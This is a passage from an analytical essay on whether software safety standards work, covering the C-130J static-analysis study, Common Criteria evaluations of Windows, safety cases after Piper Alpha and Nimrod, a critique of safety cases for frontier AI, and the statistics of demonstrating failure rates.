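### Level A against Level B on the C-130J

Sceptics have one comparison from aviation that seems to avoid many of these difficulties, because it is based directly on faults in code. Britain's Ministry of Defence chose to buy the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, and wanted extensive static analysis of its software. This means examining code without running it, for example to find places where a program could read a variable before giving it a value. *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001)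 described the ministry's experience with such methods on military avionics, and *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) summarised the results. German does not name the aircraft, but Daniels, who did some of the analysis, identifies it as the C-130J.

German found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B software. According to the Council, Level A differs from Level B mainly in requiring modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means testing must show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome. German concluded that even the most extensive testing does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds.

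Programming language appeared to matter far more, as German's figures show:

| Language | Worst program, anomalies per 1,000 lines | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (automatically generated code) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| PLM | not given | 20 | not given |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (automatically generated code) |
| Lucol | not given | 12.5 | not given |
| SPARK | not given | 4 | not given |

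About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. Martyn Thomas, a software consultant, obtained a list of these from German and included it in his slides *Issues in Safety Assurance* (Thomas, 2003). The list includes warnings that the software failed to send, misleading displays, and a timing fault that made a system run backwards.

Thomas used the study to argue that the industry should abandon safety integrity levels, and summed it up as "Higher SIL practices did not affect the defect rates". German's result doesn't support that summary, because an analysis can find no significant difference either when the two levels have equal defect rates or when the data are too few or too varied to reveal a difference.

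The total anomaly count is particularly bad at showing whether Level A software has fewer dangerous anomalies than Level B software. Suppose analysts find 1,000 anomalies in some Level B software, ten of them dangerous. If Level A methods had removed just those ten, the total would have fallen by 1%, and nobody would notice that change in a sample where the worst program had 125 times the anomaly rate of the best.

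Counting only the dangerous anomalies would be better, but it requires a lot of code. If equal amounts of Level A and Level B software contained five and ten dangerous anomalies, the difference would not be statistically significant, because chance alone gives a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. A whole aircraft might provide enough code. German puts the safety-critical software of a typical military aircraft at about 500,000 lines, which at the average rate for Ada would contain about 12,500 anomalies, about 125 of them dangerous. If half the code were Level A and had half as many dangerous anomalies as the rest, the split would be about 42 to 83, which chance would very rarely produce. So the analysis may well have produced enough data to test whether Level A reduces dangerous faults, but German's article gives no figures by level. When Thomas cited the article as data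 in a 2019 mailing-list discussion, Jones objected in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019): "This is not data, it is a summary of the data."

### Had the testing happened yet?

The most damaging criticism came from Daniels (2019), who had worked on the analysis at Lloyd's Register in 1995 and called it "flawed" in the same discussion. Lloyd's Register examined about half the software, and Aerosystems examined the rest. The schedule was tight, and his team had to analyse the code before anyone had tested it. When another engineer pressed him on whether this applied to all the code, Daniels replied that some of it might have gone through the full DO-178B verification process, but most of it had not.

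The main difference between Level A and Level B is a testing requirement. If the developers had not yet done those tests, the Level A code had not yet received the extra testing whose effect the comparison was supposed to measure.

Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK*, a brochure about the C-130J, gives a different account. It says that Aerosystems did its analysis after the aircraft was certified, found significant safety-critical errors in code already certified to Level A, and found no statistically significant difference between the levels. Praxis sold the SPARK tools, so it stood to gain if readers believed that testing misses errors. The brochure also says that Ada code had ten times as many errors as SPARK code, and C code ten times as many as Ada code. By German's averages, Ada code had about six times as many errors as SPARK code, and C code had between one and seven times as many as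 Ada code.

Both accounts of the timing could be partly right, if Lloyd's Register examined its half early and Aerosystems examined at least some of its half late. German also reports surprising amounts of dead code at both levels. Dead code usually means code that can never run, and measuring test coverage should expose it because no test can reach it. Its presence is therefore consistent with unfinished testing, but careless compliance could also explain it, and there is no way to decide without the records for each program.

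Daniels had quoted German's finding in his 2014 paper without mentioning the problem. By his account, though, he had contested the finding earlier on another mailing list and had tried but failed to reach German. Thomas replied in 2019 that if the data were as poor as Daniels said, the article was grossly misleading and "it certainly misled me". Thomas was also one of the editors of the Council's report, which used the same study to question MC/DC. So the slides and the report should count as one piece of evidence, and Thomas, who relied on it, now has doubts.

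The Council also cites a survey in which 59% of respondents said that MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors and 12% said that it never did. Graydon and Holloway warn that opinions about MC/DC may not reflect how well it works. The coverage measure is meant to show that tests based on the requirements have exercised all the code. It might therefore help by making developers write better tests from the start, and an engineer might not count that as MC/DC revealing an error.

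The gap between languages is also hard to interpret. Daniels (2014) explains in an earlier message, *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, that only one program was in SPARK, so SPARK's "average" is a single result. Lockheed wrote that program with help from Praxis, working from a precise specification in mathematical tables. Its low anomaly rate could come from the language, the specification, Praxis's help or the programmers. Ellims (2019) later raised the last possibility, asking whether the programmers who used SPARK were simply better.

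Suppliers also varied a great deal. The best C program had fewer anomalies per line than the average Ada program. Daniels analysed the worst C program, which had one anomaly for every two lines, and found that the design didn't match the requirements and the code didn't match the design. As he understands it, Lockheed cancelled that supplier's contract and bought the part elsewhere, so the most striking number in the table may describe software that the customer rejected.

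Even a perfect version of this study could not have shown whether DO-178B reduces failures, because it included no software built without the standard. Levels A and B share almost all their objectives, so they should give nearly identical results whether both work very well or not at all. The study can only help show whether the extra work for Level A is worthwhile, and it is very weak evidence even on that, because there are doubts about the timing and no figures by level. If the Praxis account is right, the study does show something few engineers would dispute, which is that Level A certification can leave dangerous faults in the code.

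### Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003

The other direct comparison comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Government-accredited evaluators check products at one of seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. Higher levels require more structured design documents, more testing and tighter control of the development environment, so the scheme builds confidence in a similar way to a process standard.

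The Council describes how evaluation usually works for commercial products. The vendor hires a specialist contractor to review the product and write the documents that the evaluators need. The vendor can often leave troublesome features out of the version under evaluation. The evaluators then read the documents and test results, and may look for obvious ways to break in. They can pass a product without deeply understanding how it works.

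Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed a Common Criteria security evaluation at EAL 4, the highest level that commercial vendors usually seek. The evaluation cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after the product's release. Users kept finding many security vulnerabilities, both before and after the evaluation ended. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft added practical steps during development, including static analysis tools and threat modelling, in which engineers work out how an attacker might approach the system. Before undergoing any Common Criteria evaluation, Windows Server 2003 had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities of Windows 2000.

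This comparison can't show how evaluation affected Windows 2000, because there was no unevaluated copy to compare it with. The newer system had a different development process and came from a company that had learned from several more years of attacks. The evaluation also finished long after Windows 2000 shipped, so it had little chance to influence the original code. And the account comes from a Microsoft insider, a committee member who took part in the work.

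About 18 months later, Windows Server 2003 passed an evaluation against the same set of requirements as Windows 2000, although it had about half as many critical vulnerabilities. A buyer who looked only at the certificates would have had no reason to prefer the safer product. Microsoft attributed the improvement to fewer coding errors, but Common Criteria evaluators do not examine a product at that level of detail. They also concentrate on security features such as access control, while an attacker can use a weakness anywhere in the system.

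The Council's second example is a 2006 comparison of database products, in which a product that had completed several Common Criteria evaluations had a higher vulnerability rate than one that had completed none. Vulnerability counts depend partly on how hard people look, and products that attract more attackers may also be the ones whose customers insist on certification. The Council concludes that there is no evidence that evaluated products have fewer vulnerabilities than others, so buyers shouldn't assume they do.

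That conclusion is reasonable for certificates at EAL 4 and below. The examples provide very little evidence about the top three levels, which require formal specification. Of more than 400 evaluated products other than smartcards, only seven had reached EAL 5 or higher. Applying the result to safety standards is also risky. According to the Council, most reported security vulnerabilities are mistakes in the code, whereas most other failures caused by developers begin with the requirements. DO-178B also calls for much closer examination of code than a typical Common Criteria evaluation does. The Windows case does show that a large, expensive certification scheme can operate for years while its certificates fail to distinguish better products from worse ones. Aviation certification might be different, but someone would have to measure its results to know.

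### Why there are so few comparisons

Direct comparisons like these are rare, and both predate 2008. The Council wrote in 2007 that evidence that certification schemes work was "hard to come by". Partly for that reason, it proposed relying on explicit evidence about each system. Graydon and Holloway reached much the same conclusion about the evidence for such schemes after their 2014 workshop.

At least one project has tried to collect such evidence. NASA's *Plan for Software Aspects of Certification for the Guidance and Control Software* (2013) describes a project that began in 1985 at the Research Triangle Institute. Its aims included recording the faults that occur during development and in operation, and observing how well processes that comply with DO-178B work. Graydon and Holloway cite the project among earlier studies of standards, but it did not change their overall judgement.

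Software failures are hard to investigate partly because, unlike a fractured wing, failed software rarely shows evidence of the failure. Investigators need design documents and detailed logs instead, and often only the manufacturer has the knowledge to interpret them. The Council points out that the manufacturer may then have a conflict of interest.

*Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (McDermid, 2014) argues that showing a correlation between standards and accidents is infeasible, because too much depends on the skill of the engineers and managers, and companies interpret the same standard differently. It suggests testing the more modest claim that the higher levels of a standard reduce uncertainty about the software more than the lower levels do.

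Researchers would list the ways the software could still be wrong after a team met each requirement, then check whether the list gets shorter as the level rises. For example, MC/DC testing gives some assurance that the software meets its safety requirements, but it could miss errors that appear only while the program runs. Code reviews or static analysis would reduce that doubt but raise new ones about whether the reviewer is competent or the tool is sound. McDermid would start with a review by experts on paper, which is cheap, then move on to experiments, perhaps with students, and then to company data if the first results justified it.

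He speculates that some standards would fail, and gives the railway software standard EN 50128 as an example. The techniques in its successor, EN 50716, are the same for levels 1 and 2, so a review of them might find no reduction in uncertainty between the two levels. That would be good evidence against treating level 2 software as ten times more dependable than level 1. It would not show that either level is unsafe, or that railways would have had as many failures without the standard.

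## The case for judging the system instead of the process

Some engineers and regulators accept that good process matters but think regulators should not base a system's certification on it. They want developers to state what the system will safely do, provide evidence, and explain why the evidence supports the statement. Regulators would then use that argument to decide whether to let the system into service.

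The National Research Council proposed a version of this for software in 2007, in the same report that criticised existing certification schemes. The committee agreed that a better process can lead to better software, but thought the correlation was too weak to show that any particular program is dependable.

### Claims, evidence and expertise

Under the Council's proposal, a developer first makes an explicit claim, stating which properties users can rely on, what is assumed about the system's surroundings, and how dependable each property is, preferably as a number. Developers have to choose which properties matter most, because making a complex system highly dependable in every respect is too expensive.

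The claim also has to cover the whole system, including the people in it. If an aircraft is safe only when its pilots respond in a certain way, the claim has to include how likely they are to do so. The committee gives the example of a car whose airbags went off if the driver braked with the radio on while someone was operating a rear window. Engineers found the fault by simulating the car's electronics together, and would probably not have found it by checking the radio or the window alone.

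The developer then sets out the evidence in what the Council calls a dependability case, which combines test results with analysis. As a rule of thumb, reviewing the case should cost no more than a tenth as much as writing it. Developers can choose their own methods, so they need enough expertise to know which ones suit the system.

Process still matters under this proposal. Testing one version of a program provides little evidence about the version a company ships, so the Council wants a rigorous process that ensures the evidence applies to the product. It also thinks developers must plan the case from the start, because they can rarely build one for finished software. The summary published by the National Academies describes software as "guilty until proven innocent", with the burden of proof on the developer. Sometimes the developer will not be able to meet that burden at a reasonable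 cost, and will have to simplify the system or not build it.

### Piper Alpha

The dependability case is closely related to the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. They became much more prominent after July 1988, when the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha exploded, killing 167 of the 229 people on board.

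Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp recount in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* that workers had restarted a pump after maintenance and that high-pressure condensate, a mixture of light hydrocarbons, leaked through a faulty flange. Offshore safety law then consisted mostly of detailed rules. Operators could follow them without studying the particular dangers of their own platforms, and had little incentive to do more.

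Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, proposed that the operator keep the main responsibility for safety and prepare a comprehensive safety case, which the regulator would continuously review. The government accepted this in November 1990 (Hansard, 1990), and it became law in 1992. Operators had to identify their major hazards and reduce the risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, this means reducing a risk until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

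Wilkinson writes in *“The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation” by Nancy Leveson* that Cullen recommended a mixture of rules and goals, and that Britain adopted both. The offshore record is therefore evidence about the combination.

### One claim about a reactor

McDermid's method for listing the remaining doubts about a piece of software can also show what a safety case adds to testing. It uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which divides an argument into a claim, the data for it, a warrant (the reason the data support the claim), qualifications (the conditions on which the claim depends) and rebuttals (the ways those conditions could fail).

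Consider the reactor shutdown controller again. Suppose it reads three temperature sensors, ignores any that it has flagged as faulty, averages the rest, and closes the feed valve if the average is above the limit. The team has tested it against its requirements and achieved MC/DC, the coverage measure that DO-178C demands for its most critical software. McDermid's general argument about such tests would then look like this:

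| Part | For the shutdown controller |
|---|---|
| Claim | The program closes the valve within two seconds whenever the temperature passes the limit |
| Data | Every test passed, and the tests achieved MC/DC |
| Warrant | The tests exercised every decision in the program, so the requirement holds whichever path the program takes |
| First qualification | Values set on one path do not cause trouble on another |
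| Rebuttal | Operators raise the limit to clean the reactor, and the program never lowers it again |
| Second qualification | The program does not crash while running |
| Rebuttal | All three sensors are flagged as faulty, and the program divides by zero |

Two tests could achieve this coverage. In the first, all the sensors work and the reactor is too hot. In the second, one sensor is flagged and the reactor is cool. The sensor check and the comparison with the limit have each come out both ways, but neither test has all three sensors flagged at once. The cleaning fault could also go undetected if nobody tests a normal run straight after a clean, because separate tests of cleaning and normal running can both pass.

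The team could use static analysis to look for the division by zero, if it trusts the tool, or fit a valve that springs shut when it loses the controller's signal. With the valve, a crash would stop the feed as long as the signal drops when the program stops, which the team can test on the real equipment. Someone judging the whole system can credit the valve's benefit, which tests of the code alone would never show.

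These doubts all concern whether the program meets its requirement. McDermid separately considers doubts about the requirement itself, which might, for example, set a temperature limit that is wrong for start-up. Tests in realistic conditions might expose such a mistake, and McDermid thinks only testing can confirm that engineers have understood the real world, including the people who operate the system.

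The team finishes this exercise with a list of remaining doubts, limited to those somebody thought of, but it does not know how likely the valve is to stay open. Some researchers have proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Their proponents usually present an example in which the answer looks plausible, rather than an experiment.

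### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that was at about 400 degrees. The Nimrod fleet's safety case was only 18 months old. It had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

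*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the lawyer who led that review, describes how this happened. The aircraft's original manufacturers wrote the safety case without involving anyone at the Nimrods' home base, where few people knew it existed. The safety case left 40% of the risks without a proper answer, including the fatal one, and did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

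Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Supporters of process standards also argue from a good record when they discuss airliners, but in the Nimrod's case this reasoning discouraged people from looking for hazards. The fatal risk was among those left open, so a reviewer who asked which risks were still unresolved might have caught it.

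Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine how people had produced the case rather than whether its argument was any good. Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases at his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. So a regulator can ask for an argument about the system and still end up checking only the process used to produce it.

Even so, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the defence ministry keep them but write them in-house, give maintainers and operators a major role, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe.

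### Looking for evidence that the system is safe

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. One of her main criticisms, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson 2016, in circulation since 2011), is confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. A regulator who reads their argument may then start to think the same way instead of challenging it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs 2015) reports research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult to produce, and may be impossible.

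In *The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the company engineers who approve aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf do not suffer badly from the bias if it is such a big problem. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who prefers the way aviation certifies software, but it assumes that these engineers are largely free of the bias, and Ladkin offered no measurement of that.

Wilkinson replies that the British and Australian offshore regimes rely on a strong regulator to challenge each case, and that Leveson pays too little attention to this. He adds that rules have much the same weakness, since a rulebook amounts to a claim that anyone who follows it will be safe. Wilkinson worked for the British offshore regulator for ten years and helped develop its safety case regime, so he is partly defending his own work. He is right that the bias isn't unique to safety cases, but by his account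 their value depends heavily on who reviews them.

McDermid's scheme might help a little, because authors who use it have to write down how they could be wrong. They still choose which rebuttals to include.

### Have safety cases reduced accidents?

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. Comparing industries would reveal little anyway, because drilling for oil may be more dangerous than other work however it is regulated.

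The British regulator, HSE, evaluated its own offshore regulations in the 1990s and concluded that they were improving the industry's approach to safety. It also reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk. Companies had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995. A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards. In some companies, nobody had examined the operation so systematically before. The review's findings on safety culture were more mixed.

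The most direct study of outcomes is by Acheampong and colleagues, who analysed leaks of oil and gas from British offshore installations. Such leaks can cause disasters like Piper Alpha, and they are common enough to count. There were 4,294 between 1992 and 2012. After allowing for each installation's age, type, location and water depth, the study found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2011, or about 40% in total. They conclude that the decline reflects the commitment of companies and the regulator to reducing major hazards, in line with the principles of the safety case regime.

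The data don't support such a specific conclusion. They begin in 1992, the year of the regulations, so they cannot show whether leaks were already falling. The study has no comparison group of installations without safety cases. The model also leaves out spending on maintenance, which companies keep confidential. When the researchers added the oil price to their main model, the estimated decline shrank to 0.8% a year and was no longer statistically significant. In an alternative model it grew to about 5% a year but was also not significant.

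The timing also fits poorly with the view that safety cases caused the decline. The researchers' year-by-year estimates stay within about 8% of the 1995 level until 2004, then drop to around 40% below it from 2008 to 2010. (The estimate for 2011 jumps to nearly five times the 1995 level, which is hard to reconcile with the rest.) If writing safety cases had quickly made platforms safer, most of the improvement should have come earlier. It may have come before 1995, the first year the estimates cover, or the regime may have taken a decade to change how companies worked. But another change in the 2000s would fit these figures just as well.

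The most serious leaks did decline earlier, from about 19 a year in the late 1990s to about four by 2011/12. This is encouraging, but these are raw counts, and British oil production fell for most of the period.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak, but stress that weak evidence doesn't show that safety cases lack value. All three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method, so they had little reason to play down evidence in its favour. They point out that a safety case is very likely to have some effect, because it costs money that a company could have spent on other safety work. They therefore ask whether it does more good than the alternatives.

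Habli and colleagues sketch a study that would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a safety case with an explicit argument, a detailed log of hazards, and the usual DO-178C documents. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well engineers understood how software failures could contribute to hazards. They would then count safety incidents caused by software over five years of operation. One hypothesis is that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make little difference for a conventional wheel-braking system, but would reduce incidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport by itself. The study would be expensive, and Habli and colleagues doubt that industry would pay for it.

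### Safety cases for frontier AI

Safety cases have attracted a lot of interest in frontier AI since 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute began a research programme on them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reviews this work and argues that it uses the term "safety case" but neglects many of the methods behind it.

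Their main complaint is that the case for safety starts too late in the AI papers, which mostly address whether a finished model is safe to deploy and rely on tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour. In established practice, the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Engineers regard an aircraft as safe to fly because of decisions they made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash during tests. For an AI model, those decisions would include what to leave out of the training data.

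They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one template, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, without what McDermid calls a warrant, the argument that connects the two. A model's failure to carry out attacks in a test supports the claim only if the testers drew out its full abilities and attackers could not get more from it with better tools. Without an explicit warrant, a reader may not think to check either condition.

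Another problem is deciding what counts as a hazard. An influential paper by Clymer and colleagues considers only catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that threshold. They propose that developers identify hazards first, then record how they reduced each one and who accepted the remaining risk. For example, a developer that cannot remove all weapons-related information from its training data might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add another safeguard because refusal training is imperfect, and name someone to accept the risk that remains.

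Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are the right tool. Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that preparing a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risks throughout development. But the team that prepared the Nimrod safety case also had years to collect evidence, so this reply depends on people using the method well.

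Feakins and colleagues are more convincing when they point out an inconsistency. The early AI papers justified safety cases by their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and that justification fails if AI developers leave out the methods those industries use. This doesn't show that adopting the methods would make AI safer. Habli, who co-wrote this critique, had also co-written the paper that found only weak evidence for safety cases in those industries. If that paper's untested hypothesis about unfamiliar systems is correct, a rigorous argument might be more useful for frontier AI than for aircraft brakes.

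## Whether following a process can justify a numerical failure rate

The owner of the reactor in the earlier example may claim that its shutdown controller will fail in at most one emergency in 200, on the grounds that the developer used the methods that IEC 61508 recommends for SIL 2. The plant's risk assessment needs a figure like this, whether the regulator judges the process or the system. If the true figure is one in 20, the reactor will burst ten times as often as the owner expects.

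### From a rate to a set of methods and back again

Engineers use the tolerable failure rate to choose a safety integrity level (SIL), then use the SIL to choose the development methods. This only sets a target and the rigor of the work. Yet once the developer has used the methods, the owner concludes that the software fails no more often than the tolerable rate.

Critics object that developers who infer a failure rate from the process they followed have not measured anything. Redmill's *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* borrows Hamilton and Rees's description of the mistake: the customer required a SIL 2 system, I followed the process for SIL 2, therefore I have built a SIL 2 system. This is circular because the failure rate in the conclusion comes only from the requirement. The people who matched methods to levels relied on their judgement. Redmill adds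 that a developer can follow good methods carefully and still miss the target, and that a developer who met it could not prove it.

Redmill still thinks the methods are worth using. A developer who has followed them can truthfully say that an assessor checked the work and found the evidence that good practice calls for. That should make a buyer more confident in the software, but it usually doesn't show that the software meets the failure rate.

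The standard largely supports the critics, since it treats systematic failures as something engineers cannot generally quantify. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020) confirms that the standard deliberately leaves these failures out of its calculations. The standard instead gives each component a "systematic capability", a non-numerical grade of its suitability for a function at a given SIL.

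The owner claims the figure of one in 200 for the whole safety function, but the calculation behind it leaves out mistakes in the program. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) find it odd that the safety function's reliability requirement passes to its software when the standard doesn't require anyone to show that the software meets it. They know of very few cases in which anyone has shown this adequately.

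DO-178C avoids the problem by making no numerical claim. It specifies that developing software to a given level does not imply any failure rate.

Thomas goes further than Redmill and argues that SILs make systems less safe because developers, who cannot show that they have met the target rates, concentrate on satisfying the standard instead of making the system safe. Thomas also rejects the main reason for reserving stronger methods for higher levels, which is the assumption that they cost more. Several projects had used such methods to greatly reduce defects while saving money, and Thomas would use them at every level. This is a good argument for using the methods more widely. But the claim that SILs make systems less safe needs evidence that developers with SIL targets build worse systems than developers without them, and Thomas gives none.

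### The same methods on a large and a small program

Bishop found no technical basis for linking the recommended techniques to failure rates, and used a theory he developed with Robin Bloomfield to work out what such a link would require. If a program contains a dangerous fault that would cause failures at a rate φ, the chance that the fault stays hidden through *T* hours of realistic testing is e^(−φ*T*), so on average it contributes φe^(−φ*T*) to the failure rate after testing.

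A fault that causes frequent failures will almost certainly show up during testing, and the developer will fix it. A fault that causes extremely rare failures hardly matters. The worst case lies in between, at φ = 1/*T*, where the fault contributes 1/(e*T*). If the program contains *N* dangerous faults, then:

failure rate after testing ≤ *N* ÷ (e × *T*), where e ≈ 2.718

With 10,000 hours of testing, a program stays under the SIL 1 ceiling of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour if *N*, the number of dangerous faults, is at most 0.27. Bishop interprets a fraction of a fault as a probability, so the developer would need to be at least 73% sure that the program contained no dangerous faults, or 99.97% sure for SIL 4.

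Bishop then applied the formula to a real project that had followed a SIL 1 process and produced 200,000 lines of new code. The developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and the trend in discoveries suggested that one or two dangerous faults remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the formula gives a worst-case rate of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 allows at most one every 100,000 hours.

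This is a worst case, and the true failure rate was probably lower. The equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. But even under a favorable assumption that Bishop calls unjustified, the average time between dangerous failures would have been about 14,000 hours, well short of SIL 1. The system met its own safety requirements only because other safeguards would have contained many of these failures.

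The same process might have been good enough for a smaller program. The number of faults tends to grow in proportion to the amount of code, so Bishop estimates that a program of 10,000 lines would have had about 0.05 dangerous faults at release. With 10,000 hours of testing, that would be well within the SIL 1 allowance. A certificate that the developer used SIL 1 methods would be the same for both programs, although the larger one might have twenty times as many dangerous faults.

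### How long it takes to measure the rate directly

A developer could avoid the inference from methods by running the finished software and counting failures. The calculation applied earlier to accident-free railway hours also shows how long this takes. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, a developer who sees none in *t* hours has confidence 1 − *a* that the rate is no higher than *r* when:

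e^(−*rt*) = *a*, so *t* = −ln(*a*) ÷ *r*

Since −ln(0.05) is about 3.0 and −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, this gives the following test times, provided that no failures occur:

| Dangerous failure rate to be shown | Hours at 95% confidence | Hours at 99% confidence | Years for one copy at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 |
| 10⁻⁵ (ceiling of SIL 1) | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
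| 10⁻⁶ (ceiling of SIL 2) | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 |
| 10⁻⁷ (ceiling of SIL 3) | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| 10⁻⁸ (ceiling of SIL 4) | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ (aviation's guide for catastrophic failures) | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 340,000 |

Thomas thinks that even heroic testing is unlikely to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour at 99% confidence, which would require running one copy for more than five years. On that view, testing can't show that continuous control software meets even SIL 1.

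Two 1993 papers made this limit widely known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure over a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with the observer's prior beliefs. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen software run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing.

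The limit is much less severe for software that acts only on demand, like the reactor's shutdown controller. To be 95% confident that the controller fails in at most one emergency in 200, testers need about 600 simulated emergencies in a row without a failure (3.0 ÷ 0.005). If each takes ten minutes on a test rig, the tests take about 100 hours.

The software-based part of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, report that statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this target. The target was this modest because the plant had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system.

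Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that developers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are unlikely to require a measurement that isn't always possible, so a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. For example, an owner might rely on the SIL 2 label for the reactor controller when 600 tests could have checked the figure.

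The limit also changes with technology and money. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they set a fixed numerical limit, although others often credit them with one. Computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests, but that makes other doubts more important, such as whether the simulator behaves like the real equipment and whether the program that checks the results is correct. In a mailing-list message, *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, Jones (2025) argues that demonstrating SIL 2 to SIL 4 is "not impossible" but probably costs far more than most people would pay.

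### Debugging, redundancy and past successes

Developers have tried to get around the limit by extrapolating from the bugs they fix. Software fails less often as they remove bugs, and a statistical model can project that improvement into the future. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Assuming that such trends would continue, they calculated that finding enough bugs to reach the aviation target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

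Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves much more slowly as faults are fixed, because those that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and most models of reliability growth leave this out.

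Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Voting can still help, but developers can't calculate how much without knowing how often the versions fail together. For an aviation target, measuring those shared failures takes as long as testing the whole system.

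A developer might instead point to earlier products. Suppose that a method has produced software of the required reliability in all *n* projects so far. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next project will succeed at:

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

If a method has met the reliability target on all ten past products, the formula gives an 11/12 chance that the next product will meet it too. Reaching 99% would take 98 successes without a failure. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and that someone knows the old products achieved the required reliability. For aviation software, nobody can know that until the product has been in service for a very long time.

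A process could justify a numerical claim without circular reasoning if researchers counted how often products built with it met their targets. The SIL tables are not based on such a count, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what a developer could claim from having followed the recommended practices.

### Software that may have no faults at all

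Rushby and colleagues link process to failure differently. Reviews, analysis and tests aim to find and remove faults, so they argue that when a thorough process finds no more, there is some reason to think that no dangerous faults are left, though this doesn't show how often the software will fail. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article likewise treated good practice as evidence that software may be perfect, and distinguished this from a failure rate, which describes imperfect software.

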